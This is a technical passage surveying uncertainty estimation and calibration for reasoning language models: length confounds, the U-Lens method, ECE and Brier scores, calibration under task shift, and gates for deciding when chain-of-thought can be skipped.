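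Two mistakes can distort the baseline. Traces cut off at the token limit are among the longest, so counting them as wrong, as David may have done, exaggerates length's value as a predictor. Braun and colleagues excluded such traces. Length may also bias the grader. Santilli and colleagues showed that a score related to length can then get credit for predicting the grader's mistakes, which is why Althoubi used exact matching.

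The second check compares traces of similar length. Braun and colleagues split the responses for each model, benchmark and run into ten equal-sized groups by token count, then averaged the AUROC across the groups. Length alone then had an AUROC of 0.524, so the grouping removed most of its influence.

The weakness of this method is that each group contains few wrong answers. Gemma 4 answered 89% of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so each group has an average of 11 wrong answers, and the groups with the shortest responses probably have fewer. A group with no wrong answers has no AUROC. Using fewer, wider groups makes the estimate less noisy but removes less of the length effect.

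The third check removes the length trend directly. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length $|y|$ of a response, then keep only the difference from that line:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta, \qquad u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty score of 3.0 for a 1,000-token trace and 5.0 for a 3,000-token trace. If the actual scores are 3.4 and 4.6, the shorter trace looks more reliable. Subtracting the predicted scores leaves +0.4 and −0.4, so the longer trace looks more reliable after the correction.

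Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily remove the trend with length. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1, uncertainty based on the probability of the whole response rose with length, as expected, but perplexity and average entropy fell. Fitting a line to raw token counts would also leave some of the trend in the top-*k* calculation above, because that score is linear in the logarithm of the length.

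None of these checks fully removes the effect of difficulty, so a fourth check compares several traces of the same question, as Yuan and colleagues did with their error probe. It takes every pair of one right and one wrong trace and records how often the right one gets the better score. Wrong traces may still be longer, so length has to be controlled here as well. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controls for both difficulty and length in a regression that includes the logarithm of length and a separate term for each model and each question. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.435 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than right ones (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second set of problems, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

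This last check can require a lot of sampling, because it uses only questions that a model answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode gave at least two wrong answers on only 25 of the problems.

### When length is worth keeping

Whether to remove the effect of length from an uncertainty score depends on what the score is for. When the score is used to choose which of a thousand answers a person will check, length should stay in, because long answers are more often wrong, whatever the reason. But anyone claiming that a few positions represent the uncertainty of a whole trace needs to show that the score still works once the effect of length is removed.

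The task matters as well. Vashurin and colleagues found that translation quality was almost unrelated to length, which depends mainly on the length of the original sentence. On GSM8K, longer answers were less accurate, probably because harder problems need more steps. Removing the whole trend there would discard real information. So for tasks like GSM8K, they use labelled examples to fit a second line, $\hat{q}(y)$, which predicts quality from length, and subtract it as well:

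$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

If expected accuracy is 0.95 at 1,000 tokens and 0.75 at 3,000, the two traces above score −0.55 and −1.15, and the longer one still looks more reliable. But the formula combines the uncertainty score with expected accuracy, and the two may have different units, so they need a common scale first. If the uncertainty scores were ten times smaller, the results would be −0.91 and −0.79, and the order would reverse. A logistic regression on length and the uncertainty score avoids this problem because it fits a weight for each.

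Length can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, an instruction to be brief would shorten traces without necessarily making them more reliable. A score that depends on length needs to be retested after such a change.

### U-Lens

Braun and colleagues designed U-Lens to find uncertainty that length doesn't capture. It combines signs of doubt in a hidden state with the average entropy of the trace, and it doesn't need labelled answers or extra samples.

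It builds on the J-lens, a method by Gurnee and colleagues that estimates how a small change in a hidden state at one layer affects the model's final layer, at that position and later ones, averaged over ordinary text. Combined with the output head, this gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden-state space. Moving the hidden state along a word's direction should make the model more likely to use that word. U-Lens is built and used as follows:

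1. Take published lists of 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty. Sort both into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Leave out words that aren't single tokens.
2. Find each word's direction at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.
3. In each category, average the uncertainty directions and the certainty directions separately, and subtract the second average from the first. This removes what the two groups have in common and leaves a direction that points from certainty towards doubt.
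4. Adjust the four directions so that they are at right angles to each other.
5. Measure how far the hidden state at the end-of-thinking marker, the token that closes the trace, points along each direction. Scale these four numbers so that their squares add up to 1, and call them $a_1, \dots, a_4$.
6. Combine them into one doubt value, $A$, and multiply it by the average next-token entropy of the trace, $\bar{H}$:

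$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\log^2\!\left(1+e^{2a_c}\right)}, \qquad S = A\,\bar{H}$$

The logarithm keeps every term positive, so certainty in one category can't cancel doubt in another. $A$ ranges from about 0.63, when all four numbers are equally negative, to 2.63, when they are equally positive. Because of the scaling in step 5, $A$ measures the balance between doubt and certainty but not how strongly either appears in the hidden state.

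Braun and colleagues measure doubt at the end-of-thinking marker because the model has processed the whole trace by then. Every trace has exactly one such position, so they don't need to average over a varying number of tokens or choose the highest values. They add entropy because they expect the model's output probabilities to contain uncertainty that doesn't appear in its words. Dividing the total entropy by the number of tokens keeps it from growing simply because a trace is longer.

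The experiments tested Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral 1.1 on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with three runs per model. Each cell below gives AUROC without length control, then with it. TokUR, one of the rival methods, runs the finished response through the model five times, four of them with slightly altered weights.

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
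|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| Average entropy | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.642 → 0.588 | 0.718 → 0.679 | 0.671 → 0.612 |
| Self-certainty | 0.678 → 0.561 | 0.722 → 0.691 | 0.608 → 0.624 |
| TokUR | 0.751 → 0.651 | 0.683 → 0.613 | 0.655 → 0.542 |
| Doubt value $A$ alone | 0.731 → 0.663 | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.685 → 0.676 |
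| U-Lens | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 |

With length control, U-Lens has the highest AUROC on all three models, ahead of the next-best method by 0.022, 0.019 and 0.047. Without length control, U-Lens leads only on Qwen3.5. TokUR beats it on Gemma 4, and even length alone beats it on Magistral 1.1. Someone who only wants to find wrong answers would lose little by counting tokens instead, although combining length with U-Lens would be worth testing.

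The maximum entropy row is also relevant to the pivot hypothesis, since maximum entropy is top-*k* selection with *k* = 1. Averaged over the three models, it does slightly better than average entropy without length control (0.677 compared with 0.673) but clearly worse with it (0.626 compared with 0.659). The most uncertain token's small advantage therefore seems to have come from length. The result might be different with 100 positions, but it is a good reason to repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison with length controlled, using the code and data they have released.

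Braun and colleagues also changed length directly. They gave 24 simple questions, such as what colour snow is, to Gemma 4 and filled the reasoning section with counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") up to 20,000, checking that the model's preferred answer stayed the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens, including TokUR, rose with the padding. Averages such as entropy and self-certainty fell towards the low values that the predictable numbers produce. The doubt value changed modestly and then levelled off. However, this experiment tested only $A$. The full U-Lens score multiplies $A$ by average entropy, which the padding lowers.

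U-Lens does more than count words of doubt. On Gemma 4, 77% of traces contained none of the listed uncertainty words, and U-Lens's length-controlled AUROC on those traces was 0.686, about the same as on all traces. Adding U-Lens's directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states could also make the model hesitate over simple questions. This shows that the directions affect what the model writes, as expected of directions built from words of doubt, but it is weaker evidence that they measure the uncertainty behind a mistake.

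A trained probe does better than U-Lens when labelled answers from the same benchmark are available. With length controlled, linear probes trained on 256 labelled responses had average AUROCs of 0.771, 0.756 and 0.720 on the three models. When Braun and colleagues applied the same probes to other benchmarks, the averages fell to 0.591, 0.616 and 0.635, below U-Lens on all three models.

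## Turning a score into a calibrated probability

An operator can use a score that ranks traces well to decide which of two answers to check first, but not to estimate how likely either is to be right. Many of the scores described so far can't be read as probabilities (average entropy, for instance, can exceed 1). Even a score between 0 and 1 may be far from the share of answers with that score that are right.

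Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 of them right, then gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 40 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so the average calibration error is 0.30. Changing the two confidence values to 0.7 and 0.4 reduces the error to zero.

The AUROC stays the same, because relabelling keeps the groups in the same order. The 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones form 9,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4,200 pairs, and the two are tied in another 4,500, each of which counts as half. That gives 6,450 out of 9,900, or 0.65.

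So the AUROC values that Xu and colleagues report don't show how often an answer with a given score is right.

### Measuring calibration

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between accuracy and average confidence by the number of answers in the bin. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ and $N$ in total:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

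The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The example shows why it helps to report them together:

| Confidence in the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
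|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.55 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.248 |

The last row assigns every answer the same probability, the overall accuracy, so it can't help in choosing between answers. Only the Brier score and the AUROC reflect this.

ECE is also rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated score. If 500 answers fall evenly into ten bins and each bin has a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.045, so a difference of 0.02 between two methods on a test of that size means little.

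### Fitting the conversion

Converting a trace score into a probability takes labelled traces and a simple fitted curve:

1. Collect finished traces from the same model and the same kind of questions that the score will face in use. Mark each final answer right or wrong, and keep the natural proportions. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would teach the curve the wrong average accuracy.
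2. Divide the questions into a fitting set and a test set.
3. On the fitting set, fit a curve that turns the score into a probability.
4. On the test set, draw a reliability diagram. Each bin is a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical one. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.
5. Compute ECE and the Brier score on the test set, next to those of a constant prediction equal to the fitting set's accuracy. Resample whole questions to get intervals.

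The usual choice for the curve is a logistic function of the score $s$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

In the example, $a = 12.5$ and $b = -10.4$ turn scores of 0.9 and 0.8 into probabilities of roughly 0.7 and 0.4. The method has only two numbers to estimate, so it works with fairly few labels, but it can't fit a curve of a different shape. Length can be included as another input if it adds information.

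Isotonic regression is more flexible because it only requires that a better score never gets a lower probability. It merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. If three groups of equal size, ordered from worst to best score, have accuracies of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the upper two both get 0.65. Isotonic regression needs more labels, and the ties it creates can change the AUROC slightly.

Neither method can fix a poor ranking. If correct and incorrect traces get similar scores, the best either method can do is assign nearly every trace the average accuracy as its probability.

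### Deciding when to decline

Once the score has been converted to a probability, an operator can have the system decline to answer whenever that probability falls below a threshold. The share of questions it still answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its risk. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) uses this setting, called selective generation, to judge confidence scores.

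The costs of mistakes determine the threshold. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0, answering pays off when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.8 when a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, and 0.5 when the two are equal. With the original labels of 0.9 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the system gives all 200 answers, of which 110 are right and 90 are wrong, for a net value of 110 − 90 = 20. With the corrected labels, it answers only the better group, and the net value is 70 − 30 = 40. Coverage falls from 100% to 50%, and risk falls from 45% to 30%.

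Some uses don't need calibration. An operator who wants to send the least reliable fifth of answers to a person can find the cutoff from the scores alone. Calibration is necessary when the operator sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of checking it, or when one threshold has to work for several models or tasks.

### When the task or the model changes

A conversion from score to probability that was fitted on one task can fail on another, even if the score still ranks answers well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Reasoning models often reach several answers within one trace, so they split the traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, to find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small probe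 to predict that mark from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the part.

One study used AIME 2025 to test probes with different training data on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe's training data | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AIME problems | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 0.76 | 0.28 |
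| KnowLogic | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error is three times as large. The test's 323 intermediate answers come from only 30 problems. Moving a probe between GSM8K and MATH did little harm to its calibration, with an ECE of 0.04 in one direction and 0.08 in the other.

One cause is a change in how many answers are right. In the data Zhang and colleagues collected for this model, 77% of intermediate answers were right on MATH and 35% on AIME. If right answers get similar scores on both tasks, and so do wrong ones, the correction is simple. With $\pi$ as the old share of right answers and $\pi'$ as the new one:

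$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A calibrated probability of 0.8 on MATH would become 0.39 on AIME. The ranking wouldn't change, because the formula multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

But this can't be the whole explanation. On KnowLogic, 44% of the answers were right, much closer to AIME's share, and the same correction would lower 0.8 only to 0.73. The probe's outputs for right and wrong answers have probably shifted as well, and correcting for that shift requires labelled answers from the new task.

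Switching to a new model causes similar problems. A probe can't run on a model with hidden states of a different size, and the same score based on token probabilities can correspond to a different accuracy. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) put DeepConf's token confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result. On AIME problems, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 0.91 and got 63% right, while QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, averaged 0.80 and got 87% right. A threshold of 0.85 would tend to favour the less accurate model.

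### Whether written reasoning helps

In the earlier pencil trace with the line "3 × 14 = 45", the model would assign the answer tokens for 53 a probability close to 1, because 53 follows from the text. The model might still state a confidence of only 70% if asked, and several new traces might give answers other than 53. Studies of how written reasoning affects calibration reach different conclusions largely because they measure confidence in different ways.

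Welch and colleagues compared three of these numbers in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four models on four datasets, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With reasoning, the ECE of the answer's token probability got worse in 13 of the 16 combinations, while the ECE of agreement improved in all 16. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

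They also asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Reasoning improved the calibration of this probability in 10 of the 16 combinations. On OK-VQA, which tests general knowledge about images, reasoning worsened calibration for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. Calibration error depends on both accuracy and confidence, so it can rise without any increase in confidence.

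The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, are typical. The prediction rejection ratio measures ranking, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

| Confidence | ECE, without → with reasoning | Rejection ratio, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.432 → 0.219 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.473 → 0.557 |
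| Agreement among ten samples | 0.242 → 0.135 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to "implicit answer conditioning", meaning that by the time the model writes its answer, the trace has already revealed it, whether or not it is right. To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the answer appeared in the trace, masked every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking considerably worse, so the test is harder to interpret there.

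Xu and colleagues' probe score may share this weakness, since low answer entropy late in the trace could mean only that the preceding text already determines the answer.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied the confidence that a model states in words, as a percentage. They asked a 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model 270 questions and controlled the length of its reasoning, appending "Wait," if it tried to stop early. With no reasoning, accuracy was 41% and the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and the AUROC to 0.80. On questions that only required recalling a fact, the AUROC rose although accuracy didn't.

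They describe this as better calibration, but AUROC again measures ranking. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of calibration. After reasoning, the model's stated confidence averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, or about 89% overall, which is 26 points above its accuracy. Confidence in wrong answers was higher without reasoning, so the gap there must have been at least about 45 points. Calibration therefore improved, partly because more answers were right, but the stated percentages remained far too high.

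Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore alternatives in writing before it can estimate one. Their evidence, that a separate model could reconstruct very similar confidences from the trace alone, doesn't fully support this conclusion. Probes by David and by Yuan and colleagues found signs of later success or failure in hidden states early in a trace, so a model may hold information about its reliability that it doesn't put into words.

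Zhang and colleagues' probes extract that kind of information. They are trained on labels that mark answers as right or wrong, so their outputs are the closest of these numbers to a probability of being right. Across six reasoning models and four datasets, with training and test questions from the same source, the ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues summarise the ECE as below 0.1, but three of the 24 values are 0.13 or 0.14.

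A low ECE didn't always mean the probe was informative. For the 8B model on KnowLogic, the probe had an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.23. Since 44% of the answers were right, always predicting 0.44 would give a Brier score of about 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

The training method is another reason to check calibration separately. Zhang and colleagues balanced the classes by weighting right answers by the ratio of wrong to right ones, times an adjustable factor. On data where 77% of answers are right, the ratio alone would turn a true probability of 0.77 into an output of 0.5. The low calibration errors suggest that the adjustable factor largely cancelled this shift, but Zhang and colleagues chose that factor mainly for accuracy.

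They also compared the 8B reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base. The ordinary model's probe ranked answers less well and had a higher calibration error. They take this as a sign that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model's probe had at most 1,000 training examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259 from its traces. A fairer test would give both probes the same number of examples.

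Using the probe to stop a MATH trace at the first answer with a probability above 0.85 saved about 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and kept accuracy at 88.6%. The ECE covers all intermediate answers, but this rule selects only the first one above the threshold, so the selected answers need a separate calibration check.

### What extra samples buy

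The vision-language results favour agreement among samples, but each sample from a reasoning model is another long trace. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much each additional trace helps. They tested three models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement and the plain average of the two. With several traces, stated confidence is the average over those that gave the most common answer. The values are AUROCs:

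| Subject | Stated, 1 trace | Stated, 8 traces | Agreement, 2 traces | Agreement, 8 traces | Both, 2 traces | Both, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence over two traces ranks answers better than using either signal alone over eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two traces can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence separates them. The exact weighting of the two signals made little difference.

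AIME inflates the average gain in mathematics. It has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the average, and its AUROC rises by 0.231 between one trace with stated confidence and two traces with both signals. On the other two mathematics tasks, the average AUROC rises from 0.737 to 0.816, about the same as the 0.812 reached by eight traces with stated confidence alone.

Agreement between traces can be a stronger signal than stated confidence. On law questions, agreement between two traces had an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence reached 0.594 with eight traces.

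Del and colleagues chose not to measure calibration, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement takes only a few values. Their combined score therefore still needs a fitted conversion to a probability. Each number of traces needs its own conversion, because full agreement among eight traces is much stronger evidence than agreement between two. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, two traces will both give it 36% of the time, and eight will all give it less than 2% of the time. Sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, and measuring how common such mistakes are requires labelled answers.

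### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

People who read a trace also pick up confidence from its wording. "This must be 42" sounds surer than "maybe it's 42". Gani and colleagues tested whether such wording matches estimates of the model's internal confidence. For each step $s_i$ they computed

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

where $D$ is how decisive the step sounds, as rated by another language model, and $C$ is the internal estimate. A step that sounds 0.9 certain and has an internal confidence of 0.6 gets 0.7. They average the steps in each trace, then combine the traces so that every part of the model's usual confidence range counts equally.

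They obtained $C$ in three ways. The first was the rescaled DeepConf value. The second combined token probabilities with hidden states and carried uncertainty forward from earlier steps. For the third, they sampled ten continuations from the text before a step and counted how many were consistent with that step.

The three estimates often disagreed about the same traces. Across traces, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.631 for DeepConf but only 0.104 for the sampled continuations. So how faithfully a model appears to express its confidence depends heavily on which internal estimate is used.

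Training on long reasoning traces made models sound less certain without a matching drop in the confidence estimated from their hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B on graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while the hidden-state estimate rose from 0.91 to 0.93. Agreement between the two measures fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The retrained model wrote more hesitations and corrections, which evidently weren't reliable signs of low confidence.

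However, a model that always sounds certain will score well on this measure if its internal estimates are always high, even if its wording never follows changes in them. This may partly explain why the original Qwen2.5-7B did so well. Dividing DeepConf's values by 10 instead of 8 would also change the measured match, even though the model is the same.

Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that ask a model to express its uncertainty faithfully, including one that had worked for ordinary models. Accuracy improved, but the match barely changed.

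Even when a model's wording matches its internal estimates well, it can be a poor guide to whether the answers are correct. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's decisiveness averaged 0.68, and its three internal estimates averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. The match scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, but only 6% of the model's answers were right.

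## Deciding when written reasoning can be left out

A confidence estimate made before the model writes a trace can also indicate whether it needs one. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-32B is only about five points more accurate with a trace than without one, so most of its traces there probably don't change whether the answer is right.

A trace is worth writing if it would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It adds nothing when the model would be right without it or wrong either way. Most of the rules below try to recognise only the first of these two cases.

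### Xu and colleagues' rule

The rule that Xu and colleagues propose uses Tele-Lens, their probe for the final answer, on the opening of the trace:

1. Let the model write the first five tokens of its trace.
2. At each of these positions, use the probe to get a probability $p_i$ for each of the 20 possible answer tokens.
3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities and divide it by its largest possible value:

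$$\bar{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i}{\log 20}$$

4. If $\bar{H}$ is below a threshold at any of the five positions, stop the trace, switch off the model's thinking mode and have it answer directly. Otherwise, let the trace continue.

The probe only decides whether to write the trace. The answer itself comes from the model.

A threshold of 0.1 is strict. If the probe's probability is split between two answers, the leading one needs a probability of about 0.91. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 19 tokens, the leading answer needs about 0.96. At a threshold of 0.2, these figures fall to 0.71 and 0.90.

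The fixed scale of 20 answers causes a problem for questions with only two. On Parity, a probe that is split evenly between "even" and "odd" has a normalised entropy of 0.23, even though this is no better than guessing. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore leave out the trace on the questions that need it. An even split over five options scores 0.54. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of options in each question would put all tasks on the same scale.

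Xu and colleagues tested four thresholds on Qwen3-32B and on their trained 7B model. The table gives the percentage of chains the rule left out and the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over all twelve tasks.

| Model and threshold | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | QuALITY | GPQA | MuSR | Zebra | All 12 tasks | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.02 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.03 |
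| Qwen3-32B, 0.05 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.78 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.77 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 28.8 | 20.2 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 0 | 6.19 | −0.37 |
| Trained 7B, 0.02 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 26.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.07 | −0.15 |
| Trained 7B, 0.05 | 27.4 | 22.0 | 41.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 9.12 | −0.32 |
| Trained 7B, 0.1 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 13.33 | −0.47 |
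| Trained 7B, 0.2 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 12.0 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 21.63 | −1.42 |

On the other six tasks (Parity, Cycle, Subsum and the three sets of mathematics problems), the rule left out almost no written reasoning. This was right because Qwen3-32B does far worse on all six without it. On GSM8K, for instance, the model's accuracy falls from 97.9% to 49.0%.

Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that the rule can leave out "up to 16.2%" of chains with an overall accuracy drop of 0.03. Both numbers are in the table, but the 16.2% is for CommonsenseQA alone, while the 0.03 is an average over all twelve tasks, where the rule left out 2.77% of the chains. Seven of the twelve tasks had no changed questions, so the average could hardly move.

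### What the rule costs and saves

A fairer measure is the number of correct answers lost for every 100 chains left out. The figures below are calculated from Xu and colleagues' tables, assuming 500 test questions per task (AIME has 30, but the rule left out none of its chains). The last column uses Qwen3-32B's accuracy with and without a chain to estimate the loss if the same number of chains in each task had been left out at random.

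| Model and threshold | Chains left out | Right answers lost | Lost per 100 left out | Expected loss at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | 166 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.2 | 371 | 22 | 6 | 32 |
| Trained 7B, 0.1 | 800 | 28 | 4 | – |
| Trained 7B, 0.2 | 1,298 | 85 | 7 | – |

At a threshold of 0.1, the rule selects questions well for Qwen3-32B. It lowered average accuracy by 0.03 points, while random choice would have lowered it by about 0.23. The early signal therefore identifies individual questions that the model can answer directly, not just tasks where direct answers tend to be right.

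This advantage seems to disappear for the less certain questions. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves out another 205 chains and loses another 20 answers, while leaving out 205 chains at random would have lost about 18. Switching off written reasoning for every CommonsenseQA question is a much simpler rule and does about as well. It would leave out 500 chains and lose about 24 answers, although it would save slightly less text because CommonsenseQA traces are short.

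The stricter threshold of 0.1 would save Qwen3-32B only about 0.7% of its reasoning text if tasks are weighted equally, or about 1% if questions are. These figures assume that the omitted traces were of average length for their tasks. The real saving is probably smaller, since questions with an obvious answer tend to get shorter traces. By the same calculation, the 7B model would save 9% or 10%, but its traces were much shorter to begin with.

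The 7B result also depends on how the model answers without a trace. It has no thinking mode to switch off, so Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to answer directly and used it to measure accuracy without reasoning. If the rule also relied on this second model, an operator would have to run both.

Five hundred questions per task are too few to establish a loss as small as 0.03 points. The two lost answers are a net figure and might reflect five losses and three gains. If 5% of the 166 direct answers differed in correctness from the reasoned ones, chance alone would typically shift the net result by about three answers, or 0.05 points. The true loss could therefore be zero or several times the reported one. If there were two losses and no gains, the simplest case, the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 0.1 to 4.3 answers per 100 chains left out. The three strictest thresholds,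 which leave out 63, 107 and 166 chains, all show the same −0.03, probably because of the same two answers.

Xu and colleagues present the rule as a proof of concept because the probe needs a fixed list of answers. They also did not test the rule on a task the probe had never seen, where an operator would most need to know whether it still works.

### Answering first and reasoning if unsure

A model can also answer directly first and write a trace only if its confidence in that answer is low. This needs no trained probe and may use a better signal, since Qwen3-32B's direct answers were more accurate than the probe's predictions from the opening of the trace.

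Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, compared four measures of confidence in the direct answer:

- The perplexity of the answer's tokens.
- The margin, which is the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices.
- P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false.
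- A number between 0 and 1 that the model states along with its answer.

They tested three models on about 10,000 questions from seven datasets, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and reading. They used a random tenth of the questions to find the threshold that used the fewest tokens while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning. They then applied that threshold to the other nine tenths, and repeated the procedure 100 times with different splits.

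The table shows the measure that saved the most chains for each model. The last column compares the tokens saved per question with the saving from never writing a trace. The oracle is a hypothetical rule under which the model writes a trace only when its direct answer is wrong.

| Model | Best measure | Chains left out | Left out by the oracle | Accuracy change | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
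| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 31.9% | 54.1% | −0.8 | 65 of 483 |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 26.2% | 67.8% | −1.0 | 171 of 879 |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 9.2% | 57.8% | −0.7 | 87 of 1,265 |

These gates left out far more chains than Xu and colleagues' rule at 0.1, but they were allowed to lose up to one point of accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) lost about 4 answers per 100 chains left out, compared with 1 and 6 for the probe at its two thresholds. The datasets differ, so this doesn't show which signal is better. Testing both on the same questions would settle it, and if they performed equally well, P(True) would be easier to adopt.

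The share of tokens saved can be much smaller than the share of reasoning chains left out. GPT-OSS-20B left out 32% of its chains but saved only 13% of the tokens, because the questions it answered directly would have had short chains anyway.

No measure worked for every model. The margin and perplexity did better than random choice for GPT-OSS-20B at every rate of reasoning, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best measure, and the procedure produced no threshold for margin or perplexity that saved anything. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute this to scores that cluster in a narrow range. Users therefore have to choose the gate again for each model, using labelled questions.

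Savings also depend on the task. On MMLU, StrategyQA and MuSR, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always reasoning with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K they could save little because the direct answers were mostly wrong. On GPQA many direct answers were right, but confidence didn't separate them well from the wrong ones. Averaging over all seven datasets hides these differences. It also overstates a gate's advantage over random choice, since a gate could beat random choice just by recognising which dataset a question came from.

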